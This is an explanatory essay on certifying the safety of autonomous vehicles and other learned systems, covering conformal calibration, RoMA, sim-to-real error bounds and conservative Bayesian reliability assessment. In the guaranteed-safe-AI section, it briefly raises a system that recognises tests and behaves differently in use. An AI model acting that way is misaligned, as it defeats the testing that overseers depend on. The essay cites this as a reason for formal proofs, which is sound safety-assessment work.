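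Both examples rely heavily on such assumptions. The researchers assumed that the sensor guarantees hold, that the speedometer is accurate, and that full braking has a 99% chance of slowing the car as expected. The last assumption accounts for one of the remaining 5.4 percentage points. They also left the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. The braking system's proofs took a long time to write by hand, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs, so an error by the AI cannot get a false statement accepted.

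### Calibrating a threshold

Engineers can use conformal prediction on a component that nobody can prove correct. They use test data to choose a setting that keeps the component's errors below a limit, rather than measuring how often it fails with fixed settings.

Suppose the van's camera sometimes overestimates the distance to a cyclist. Engineers collect 999 cases in which they know the true distance, calculate the overestimate in each, and sort the overestimates from smallest to largest. If the 990th is 1.2 metres, the van subtracts 1.2 metres from every future estimate. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the 999, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. The chance that it exceeds 1.2 metres is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, for *n* cases and an error limit of α, engineers subtract the overestimate in position (*n*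 + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The error limit holds however poor the camera is, but a worse camera leads to a larger correction and more unnecessary braking.

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error and other settings, including a threshold for abstaining. Suppose the van slows down and asks for help whenever the camera's confidence is below some threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of cases in which the van goes ahead and is wrong. With *n* calibration cases, engineers choose the lowest threshold at which

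(number of such errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 9,999 cases and a limit of one error in 1,000 cases, they can allow nine errors. The limit applies to all cases, including those in which the van asks for help. If the van asks for help in 90% of cases, it can make one error in every 100 cases in which it goes ahead and still meet the limit.

The usual guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so the error rate from a particular set can exceed the limit. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, about one set in 20 leads to a true error rate above 1.6%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% can use the 995th smallest overestimate instead of the 990th. For a limit of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, they need 29,956 cases and must use the largest overestimate, so calibration requires as much data as the zero-failure test.

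The limit also applies only to the average over the situations in which the van operates. If 5% of demands come at night, the camera could be wrong on 20% of those and never by day, and still meet a 1% limit. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but each additional group needs its own data. No method can guarantee a useful limit for every individual situation without further assumptions.

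### RoMA and the tail of the bell curve

RoMA, the statistical test in the certification scheme of Levy and Perl, can report very low failure rates from few samples because it assumes the shape of a distribution. Levy and Katz introduced it in *RoMA* (2021). The test starts from one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and generates many copies with small random changes. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the neural network assigns to any wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, their average and spread determine how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence level, even if none did so in the sample. RoMA checks the fit with the standard Anderson-Darling test. If the values don't fit, it rescales them and checks again, and if they still don't fit, it stops without a result.

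Suppose 1,000 copies give a wrong answer an average confidence of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a confidence above 0.5 counts as a failure. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a bell curve gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The zero-failure bound for the same 1,000 copies is 3 in 1,000, which is three million times higher. The difference comes entirely from assuming a bell curve.

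The bell curve, like the curve fitted to near misses, can leave out a separate, rarer fault. If one disturbance in 100,000 makes the network miss the pedestrian, there is a 99% chance that the sample doesn't reveal it, and the true failure rate is 10,000 times the estimate. A good fit means only that the sample did not contradict the assumption, although Levy and Katz write in *RoMA* that the check "guarantees the soundness" of the results. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

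The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy is a comparison with an exact method. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares it with Exact Count, which repeatedly divides the range of possible inputs into smaller regions until it has measured the share that produces failures. Levy and Perl report that the networks tested included 300-neuron models for avoiding aircraft collisions. Wherever Exact Count finished within 24 hours, RoMA took about eight minutes and its result differed by no more than 1%. Another comparison tested a language model on text with random typing errors. RoMA's estimates of how often the answer stayed the same were 94.44% and 93.94%, and the exact figures were 94.61% and 93.84%.

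These results support RoMA as a quick way to measure failure rates of a few per cent, but not as a way to check a limit of 10⁻⁹, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times that limit. The assumption that confidence values follow a bell curve can also fail in practice. In the tests with typing errors, the values often did not fit one even after rescaling. The estimates were still close, but Levy and Perl accept that the method cannot give a formal guarantee in such cases.

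They suggest narrowing or redefining the range of disturbances until the values fit. This creates a selection problem, because the certificate would then cover whichever disturbances suited the method. It also weakens their rule that an authority should fix the range before testing, although they ask for clear labelling of whatever remains uncertified.

gRoMA extends the method from one input to a whole category, such as all images of pedestrians. It draws images at random, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, averages the results, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The margin allows for the choice of images but not for errors in RoMA's estimate for each image. Leaving out misclassified images is an even bigger problem for a safety claim. If the network misses 1% of pedestrians in undisturbed images, those failures never enter the average. Neither method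 can therefore establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for a braking system. Levy and Perl themselves call for research into methods that do not assume a distribution, including conformal prediction.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its world model

*Towards guaranteed safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can give an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

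The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only a sample. This matters most for a system that might recognise a test and behave differently in use. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people can use proofs written by an AI they don't trust, as the drone example shows on a small scale.

A safety proof is only as reliable as its world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to 10⁻⁹ per demand, but an assessor sees a 1% chance that the model omits something important. Suppose also that, if it does, harm would occur on one demand in 1,000. For this assessor, the probability of harm on the next demand is about 10⁻⁵, and tightening the proven bound to 10⁻¹² would barely change it.

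One reply is that a world model does not have to be accurate if it errs on the side of danger. The first lane-keeping bound did this by holding for any disturbances of a given size, but at 1% it was very loose. The model's assumptions can also be monitored during use. Levy and Perl, for example, propose a monitor that brings a vehicle to a safe state when conditions leave the certified range. This helps with heavy snow, which sensors can detect, but not with a danger that neither the model nor the monitor includes.

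Supporters can also point out that the learned models He and colleagues prefer can omit dangers too, and that these omissions are harder to find because nobody has written down the assumptions. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models where they are feasible, but the explicit models' assumptions may still be false.

Tests in real use can provide some of the missing evidence, because the bound they give does not depend on the world model. Testing on 30,000 real demands would almost certainly reveal the omission if it caused harm on one demand in 1,000, but would have only a 3% chance of revealing it if it caused harm on one in a million.

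## Does a bound obtained in simulation hold in the real world?

To apply a bound from simulated tests to the real van, engineers need to know how wrong the simulator could be. He and colleagues break this question down in a theorem (Theorem 1), which uses four failure rates, all counting only failures outside the verified region Ω:

- *A*, the share of simulated tests that failed
- *S*, the rate for the simulated van on simulated streets, which *A* approaches as tests accumulate
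- *M*, the rate for the real van on simulated streets
- *R*, the rate for the real van on real streets.

Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

*R* = *A* + (*S* − *A*) + (*M* − *S*) + (*R* − *M*).

By the triangle inequality, a sum is never larger than the sum of its absolute values, so

*R* ≤ *A* + |*S* − *A*| + |*M* − *S*| + |*R* − *M*|.

The last three terms are the sampling error, the error in modelling the system and the error in modelling its surroundings. If the right-hand side is below θ, the van meets the boundary.

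Suppose that, per million demands, *A* is 1, *S* is 1.2, *M* is 2 and *R* is 3. The errors are 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and the bound is 3, which equals the real rate. If the real streets were milder and *R* were only 1.5, the bound would be 2.5, because the errors are absolute values and a simulator that overstates the real rate raises the bound just as one that understates it does.

More tests reduce the sampling error, and the standard formulas bound it. The other two errors depend on how the real van behaves and how often each situation arises on real streets, which nobody knows exactly. The last error even contains *R*, the number the engineers are trying to find. The theorem therefore correctly lists the errors they have to bound, but doesn't bound any of them. He et al. accept that both modelling errors are hard to calculate. Yet their supplement claims that the approach can ensure "statistical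 consistency with the real world", which is true only if engineers already have an accurate model of it.

In the published formula, He and colleagues also fail to multiply the average over tests from outside Ω by *w*, the share of demands that fall there. Suppose *w* is 1% and the simulated van fails on one in 1,000 of those tests. These failures add 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate, but as the engineers run more tests, *A* approaches 10⁻³ and |*S* − *A*| approaches 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. Together the two terms are about 200 times too high. The condition is still safe to rely on, but very few systems could meet it. Replacing *A* with *w* × *A* corrects this, and the supplement includes *w* in the proof of the second theorem.

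### Differences and ratios

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Failure is one such event, so if the distance between simulated and real scenarios is at most *d*, then

*R* ≤ *S* + *d*.

If *S* is 10⁻⁷ and *d* is 0.001, the bound is 0.0010001, about 10,000 times the simulated rate. Yet a simulator with that *d* would be very accurate, since every probability it gives would be within 0.1 percentage points of the true value.

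Measuring the distance more precisely does not help much. Showing that *d* is at most 10⁻⁷ would also show that the real failure rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. Without further assumptions, showing this requires at least 15 million real demands, which would be enough data to bound the failure rate directly.

Small differences also add up over a run. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a formula for this. Let ε₀ be the distance between real and simulated starting conditions, ε*ₜ* the average distance between real and simulated next steps, and γ a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. As a share of the largest possible cost, the gap between simulation and reality is then at most

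ε₀ + γε*ₜ*/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, a distance of only 0.0001 per step allows a gap of about 1%.

For rare failures, a bound on the ratio of probabilities is much more useful. If no failure scenario is more than *c* times as likely in reality as in simulation, each one adds at most *c* times as much to the real rate as to the simulated one, and

*R* ≤ *c* × *S*.

If *c* is 5, a simulated bound of 10⁻⁷ becomes a real-world bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷. This result holds however large the simulator's error is on safe scenarios.

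The hard part is establishing *c*. Suppose black ice occurs on one simulated demand in 10,000, and the engineers find it 10 times in a log of 100,000 real demands. At 95% confidence, its real frequency is at most 1.7 in 10,000, so the ratio is at most 1.7. But a failure may require a combination of conditions, such as ice and a cyclist on a bend with a car close behind. If that combination occurs on one simulated demand in ten million, the log will almost certainly contain no examples. Its real frequency could then be as high as 3 in 100,000, and the ratio as high as 300. Reducing that limit to 5 would take 6 million real demands without an example, and the engineers would have to know which combination to look for.

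Engineers can instead bound the ratio of real to simulated probability separately for weather, roads and driver behaviour, then multiply the bounds, but small errors compound. If each step of an encounter can be 1% more likely in reality than in simulation, a 200-step encounter can be 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, times as likely. If the simulator never includes a low sun, the ratio is infinite for encounters in which the van's camera misses a cyclist in those conditions.

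Both measures can also exaggerate harmless differences. If a simulated van always brakes at exactly 8 metres per second squared and the real van always brakes at 7.9, the simulation never produces the real value, so the total variation distance is 1 and the ratio is infinite, although the two vans are nearly identical. It makes more sense here to bound the error in physical units. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) does this by limiting how far a mathematical model's prediction can be from a detailed simulator's average result. A similar limit could apply between a simulator and a real van. If engineers could show that the real van never needs more than 30 centimetres beyond the simulated stopping distance, they could count every simulated stop with less than 30 centimetres to spare as a failure. A bound on this stricter failure rate would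 then account for the error in modelling the brakes.

### Pairing real and simulated runs

Engineers can measure a simulator's average error by running the same situations both in simulation and in reality. They average the results of many simulated runs, then add the average difference (real minus simulated) from these paired runs. If a robot succeeds in 80% of the simulated runs, but its success rate in the paired runs is five percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 75%.

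Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined real and simulated tests of a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone. By the usual estimate, getting the same improvement without simulation would have taken over 25% more hardware testing.

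The number of real trials saved depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In the test with 60 objects, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second robot model it was 0.59, and the method saved just over 20% of the real trials. When the researchers changed the starting positions, both the correlation and the saving fell to about zero. Running more simulations did not remove this limit, because the gain levelled off within 5,000 runs. The guarantee also assumes all the objects come from one distribution, but most of the extra simulated objects came from a different collection.

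Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a similar correction for driving. With *n* pairs, *k* extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is

1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*)

times what it would be with the *n* real runs alone. With a correlation of 0.9 and far more simulated runs than pairs, the variance falls to about 19%, so each pair is worth about five real runs. Badithela and colleagues warn that confidence intervals from this kind of method can be too narrow, because engineers have to estimate the variance from few pairs.

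These savings apply to averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, extreme outcomes to other methods. For rare failures, pairing saves nothing in the worst case. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the chance that the real van fails where the simulated one is safe. If that never happens in *n* pairs, the upper bound on this chance is 3/*n*, so supporting a limit of one in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 real demands.

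He and colleagues also suggest multi-fidelity testing, with many runs in a simple simulator, fewer in a detailed one and fewest on real roads. Results from each level are used to correct those from the less realistic level before it, but the last correction, from road tests, has the same 3/*n* limit. They report no measurements for this proposal or for their proposal to estimate probability ratios. One way to estimate a ratio is to train a classifier on equal numbers of real and simulated scenarios. If it gives a scenario an 83% chance of being real, the estimated ratio of real to simulated probability is 0.83/0.17, or about 5. For a scenario unlike any in the training data, this estimate is an extrapolation.

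### Making simulated traffic realistic

A simulated crash rate is accurate only if scenarios occur with the same probabilities as in real traffic, as *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) explains. Replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded drivers cannot react to the vehicle under test. Researchers therefore model how drivers behave. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator for this purpose.

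A model can reproduce ordinary driving well and still get the crash rate wrong, because recorded driving contains so few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses this by giving simulated drivers a chance of making human errors, then adjusting the frequency of each error until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The adjustment takes several rounds because crash rates are proportional to error rates only over small changes.

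This calibration corrects totals but does not bound the ratio for any particular scenario. A model might produce the right number of rear-end crashes, but with all of them caused by distracted drivers, when some real ones happen because the sun is low. It would then contain none of the situations in which the van's camera misses cyclists.

### Testing new software on records of the old

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, trains new software in simulation but certifies it using records of the old software in real use. Suppose that in some situation the old software brakes hard half the time and the new software would do so 60% of the time. Records of hard braking then get a weight of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and the others get 0.8. The unknown probabilities of weather and traffic are the same for both versions, so they cancel out of this weighting, which is called importance sampling. Only the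 probabilities of the software's own choices remain, and engineers can calculate those exactly. An inaccurate simulator therefore cannot make the bound wrong, though it may produce software that needs more real data to pass.

The method needs old software that is already safe and sometimes takes the actions the new software would take. It also assumes independent runs, unchanging conditions and a known cap on the weights. Dejavu trims any weights that exceed the cap, which can make the bound too low.

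In three benchmarks, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its permitted rate, but the "real" environment was also a simulation. The unsafe behavior it had to limit, such as driving too fast or entering a hazard, was much more common than crashes. The method needs a lot of data for rare failures. If each demand is a single decision and the cap is 10, its formula implies that supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence takes at least 600,000 recorded demands on average. That is 20 times as many as testing the new software directly would take, but the new software doesn't have to be on the road while the data are collected.

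### How a shift weakens a conformal guarantee

Conformal calibration also depends on the data matching real use. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A learned controller proposes how hard to accelerate or brake, and a filter changes the proposal if a simple model predicts that the car will get too close. The filter adds a margin to allow for errors in the model. The researchers measured the model's error on 500 simulated steps of a tenth of a second each and based the margin on the 451st smallest error, for an error limit α of 10%.

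If new steps come from the same distribution, the next error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than this value. If the distribution of errors in use differs by a total variation distance of at most ε, no event's probability can change by more than ε, so the chance is at least

1 − α − ε.

A shift of 0.05 reduces the guarantee from 90% to 85%. A shift of 0.001 would barely change that guarantee, but it is 10,000 times as large as an error limit of 10⁻⁷.

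This guarantee concerns the model's error. To conclude that the car keeps its distance, Zhou and colleagues need further conditions, not all of which they could confirm:

| Condition | Status in the study |
|---|---|
| Calibration steps are independent draws from one distribution | Assumed |
| The shift is at most ε | Assumed, with no estimate of ε |
| An error in the model changes the safety measure by at most 1.8 times as much | Derived mathematically |
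| The filter uses the calibrated model and a margin 1.8 times the calibrated error | Confirmed on all 90,000 steps for one version |
| Every action meets the filter's requirement, including emergency braking | Not established: even full braking fell short on 812 steps |

Among the versions that updated their margin during driving, the best performer did not meet all these conditions, so its results are only empirical. It kept a safe distance from start to finish in 94.3% of 2,400 simulated drives, compared with 74.4% for a standard filter that used one model and 99.0% for a filter that checked eight models with no conformal margin. None of the three had a collision.

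The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. In a separate test, the calibrated value covered 97% of individual errors, but all 120 drives of up to 500 steps exceeded it at least once. About 79% of those drives were still safe. Nearly all the excess errors occurred while the car ahead was changing speed, because the model assumed that its speed would stay constant. The calibration data came from random cruising, so the distribution shift was large even within one simulator.

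Calibrating on the largest error in each complete drive would address this, but a larger margin changes how the car drives and therefore the errors it encounters. Engineers would have to calibrate again or bound the effect of the change. The filter also had exact positions and speeds from the simulator, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors.

### Sharing confidence among the errors

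A safety claim that combines separate bounds on the sampling error and both modelling errors can be wrong if any of the three bounds is wrong. If each bound has 99% confidence, each is wrong at most 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3%, and the combined claim has at least 97% confidence. This calculation, called a union bound, does not require the errors to be independent.

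Suppose the engineers show, each at 99% confidence, that the simulated failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷, that replacing the simulated van with the real one makes no failure scenario more than twice as likely, and that replacing the simulated streets with real ones multiplies the failure rate by at most 2.5. The real failure rate is then at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, at 97% confidence.

The permitted error need not be split equally. Simulated runs are easier to collect than real ones, so one version of the method that Badithela and colleagues tested gives 90% of the permitted error to the comparison with real runs and 10% to the simulations. The van's engineers could likewise raise the confidence in the simulated rate from 99% to 99.9% with 1.5 times as many clean simulated runs, leaving more of the permitted error for the terms that need real data.

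Combining many bounds quickly lowers the overall confidence. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* adds two error probabilities for each component of the system's state. With six components and 0.5% for each probability, the total is 6%, so the combined confidence is 94%.

The 97% confidence for the van also requires all three bounds to come from data. If the factor of 2.5 is an expert's judgement, it has no confidence level of this kind. The other two bounds then support 98% confidence, but only if the expert is right.

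## How can earlier evidence count without producing false confidence?

An expert can state a judgement as a probability, and Bayes' theorem can combine it with test results, even though the judgement has no confidence level of the kind a test has. Assessors want to do this because the zero-failure bound leaves out everything they knew before testing. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 clean tests, whether or not engineers have checked the braking software line by line. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists evidence that assessors often have in advance, such as detailed analysis of parts of the code, the quality of the development process, and successful operation elsewhere. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving a weight to evidence from operation elsewhere when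 a vehicle moves to a new area.

Regulators have relied on such evidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Regulators accepted the software at this limit because of how the developers had produced it and the extensive analysis of its code. Representative tests supported the figure at high confidence only after licensing.

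### How a prior can decide the answer

An ordinary Bayesian assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few people hold beliefs that detailed. Suppose an assessor of the van's brakes can defend only the claim that there is a 90% chance the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and has to decide how to distribute the remaining 10% among failure rates above 1 in 10,000.

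One option is to spread the 10% evenly over all rates from 1 in 10,000 up to 1. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the van misses the limit is then less than 1 in 20,000. Another is to put the whole 10% just above 1 in 1,000, which leaves a probability of about 1 in 23 after the same tests. Both priors are consistent with the assessor's statement, but the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,000. The even spread puts 99% of the doubt on rates above 1 in 100, which 1,000 tests would almost certainly have exposed, so it is less neutral than it looks.

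The choice of prior would matter much less if the tests had produced many failures. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who fills in a complete prior distribution adds unjustified assumptions, and that conclusions are very sensitive to those assumptions when there are few or no failures.

### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference starts only from beliefs the assessor can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the claim. Suppose the assessor has confidence *c* that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most *p*, where *p* > ε.

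The worst prior puts all of *c* at exactly ε, because that is the rate in the permitted range least likely to produce a long clean run. It puts the remaining 1 − *c* just above *p*, because that is the rate most likely to produce a clean run while still missing the limit. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence in *p* after *n* clean tests is therefore at least

*c*(1 − ε)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

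For the van, *c* is 0.9, ε is 10⁻⁴ and *p* is 10⁻³. After 1,000 clean tests, the first term is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and the second is 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037, so the confidence is at least 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%. Reaching 95% takes 830 tests, compared with 2,995 without the prior.

Unlike the classical 95%, this one is a probability that this particular van meets the limit, provided that the original 90% was justified.

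However many tests the van passes, this prior can never support a limit below ε, because it allows for the possibility that the rate is exactly ε.

The worst prior also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute". Suppose that after 100 clean tests, the van's assessor wants the probability that the next demand fails. The prior that was worst for the limit of 1 in 1,000 gives about 1.8 in 10,000. A prior that puts the 10% at a rate near 1 in 100 gives about 4.9 in 10,000, the true worst case. Zhao and colleagues point out that reusing a worst prior for a different claim always gives an overly optimistic result.

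Bishop and colleagues, who introduced the method, studied this probability because safety engineers need a single figure for calculations about a whole plant. Before any tests, the worst case is that a system with a failure rate above ε fails on every demand. An assessor would then need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 to use a figure of 1 in 1,000. Even a few tests can lower the figure substantially. With 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, the figure is about 1 in 95 before testing and about 1 in 1,700 after 50 demands without a failure.

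### Road tests with and without deaths

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars, using the same human death rate as Kalra and Paddock, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They imagined a developer aiming for vehicles 100 times safer than human drivers and an assessor who was 90% confident, before road testing, that the developer had succeeded. The fleet would need to drive 69 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million by the classical calculation. If the assessor were only 10% confident before testing, the fleet would need 476 million.

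The saving depends on a very strong belief that the vehicles are 100 times safer. Showing this by driving alone, even at 90% confidence, would take about 21 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could come from simulation and from verifying simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, but this evidence would have to be very good to replace that much driving.

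Deaths during testing reverse the advantage:

| Deaths seen | Limit, in deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed, ordinary 95% bound | Miles needed, conservative Bayesian, *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 0.412 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 0.872 | 6.4 billion | 78.9 billion |

The ordinary bounds in the last two rows come from the Poisson formula. Zhao and colleagues list lower classical figures of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles. But at those distances the observed death rate is about equal to the limit, so a 95% bound would not support the claim. Their comparison therefore overstates how much the conservative method adds.

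The method needs so many miles after a death because of another number the assessor must supply, the lowest physically possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a highway. This number has no effect when there are no deaths. After one death, the worst prior puts the 90% at 10⁻¹⁵ instead of ε. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car is safe. Raising the minimum to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement in the second row from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. If the minimum were zero, a single death would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of driving would restore it.

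### The probability that there are no faults

For a simple system, an assessor may be able to argue that there is some chance it has no faults. This means setting ε to zero, so enough clean tests can support any limit above zero. If the assessor is 70% confident that the van's emergency-stop software is free of faults, about 21,000 clean tests would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, compared with 29,956 without that prior confidence. Each clean test also raises the probability that the software is fault-free, but a single software failure reduces it to zero.

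Bishop and colleagues argue that experts would find it easier to support a belief that a program has no faults than a belief that it has a tiny failure rate. An expert can point to a simple function, a simple design and a formal check as reasons to think the developers got everything right. It is much harder to explain why a program that is too complex to be correct should fail only once in ten million demands.

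The argument suits the protection software of a nuclear reactor better than the software of a driverless car. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that nobody can expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The argument might apply to a separate emergency stop that uses no machine learning, but even fault-free software can stop the car too late if the camera overestimates the distance.

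### Why a long clean run can lower confidence

The formula assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this by using a model with two unknowns, the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent, and if it is higher, failures cluster. In the extreme case of λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first, which is a failure with probability *x*, so the assessor learns no more from a million tests than from one.

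Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, gives a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated, and wants to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 1% on a system with a failure rate just above the limit and λ = 1, which means all its tests have the same result. That system has a 99.99% chance of a clean run of any length. The prior puts the 75% at a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, where a clean run becomes less likely with every test. By Salako and Zhao's formula, the guaranteed confidence that the system meets the limit is 97.5% after 50,000 clean tests, but falls to 34% after 500,000 and 0.3% after a million.

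A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about five times in 500,000 tests, so seeing no failures begins to suggest that the tests cannot reveal them. Every test may have been easy, the test generator may never produce the situations in which the van fails, or the checker may miss failures.

Most engineers would conclude instead that the van is safer than they had thought. The method cannot support that conclusion, because the assessor has not said how likely rates below 1 in 100,000 are. If the assessor were 75% confident that the system has no faults, the guaranteed confidence would keep rising, though never above 98.7%. The assessor could also look for evidence against correlation, for instance by planting known failures to check that the tests detect them.

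A few real failures can help. If λ were 1, a run could not contain both failures and successes, so a failure followed by many successes rules out λ = 1. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although Salako and Zhao find that each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed.

Doubts about independence also matter to an assessor who can state a complete prior for the failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic for such an assessor.

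### Records that leave out the type of failure

Missing details in failure records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger.

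Suppose the assessor was 90% confident that the monitor's total failure rate was very low, and the monitor then misses one danger. The assessor's belief allows for a good monitor whose failures are almost all false alarms. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to miss a danger, so if the log records the type of failure, the miss is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor's calculation has to allow for a false alarm, which a good monitor could produce. The guaranteed confidence is then higher only because the log leaves out the type of failure.

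In the study's example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total failure rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without a failure, enough for 95% confidence in a limit slightly above that rate, and then fails once. The number of further clean decisions needed to regain 95% confidence depends on what the assessor knows:

| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
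|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | About 10¹⁰ |
| Its type, and that each type has a rate of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
| Its type, but no minimum rate for each type | No number is enough |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real monitor. If there are no failures, the missing detail about failure types makes no difference. Otherwise, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. The lowest result is safe to rely on, but it is zero unless each type has a minimum rate.

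It would be better to record the types from the start, but this isn't always easy. If the monitor intervenes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers then have to work out what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their model of the other road users.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

Small changes in *c* can greatly change the amount of testing needed. For the van, with ε at 1 in 10,000, the numbers are:

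| Starting confidence *c* | Clean tests for 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 56% needs more tests than the classical 2,995, while one who starts at 95% needs none. This gives a developer who wants to avoid testing a strong reason to look for an assessor who will claim 95% prior confidence.

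Zhao and colleagues suggest taking similar past systems that passed similar checks, finding what fraction later proved free of safety faults, and then allowing for weaknesses in the records. Systems based on machine learning may have few comparable cases. A safety standard is another possible source of confidence. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident in a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, partly because the developers had to meet SIL 3, the second-strictest level in IEC 61508. But Bishop and colleagues note that the standard does not specify how much confidence its evidence should provide, so the 90% is still a judgement.

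In formal elicitation, an interviewer helps experts turn their judgement into a probability, for example by asking how surprised they would be by various test results. Salako and Muhammad note that American nuclear risk assessments used this method where data were lacking. They see its purpose as making judgements transparent and less biased, and do not claim that it uncovers a correct value of *c*.

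The main defence of expert judgement is that assessors cannot avoid it. Even in a purely statistical test, somebody has to judge whether the test conditions match real use and whether the checker catches every failure. Stating that judgement as a number lets other people challenge it. According to Bishop and colleagues, it was unclear at Sizewell B how confident the assessors were in the relaxed limit, or how confident they needed to be.

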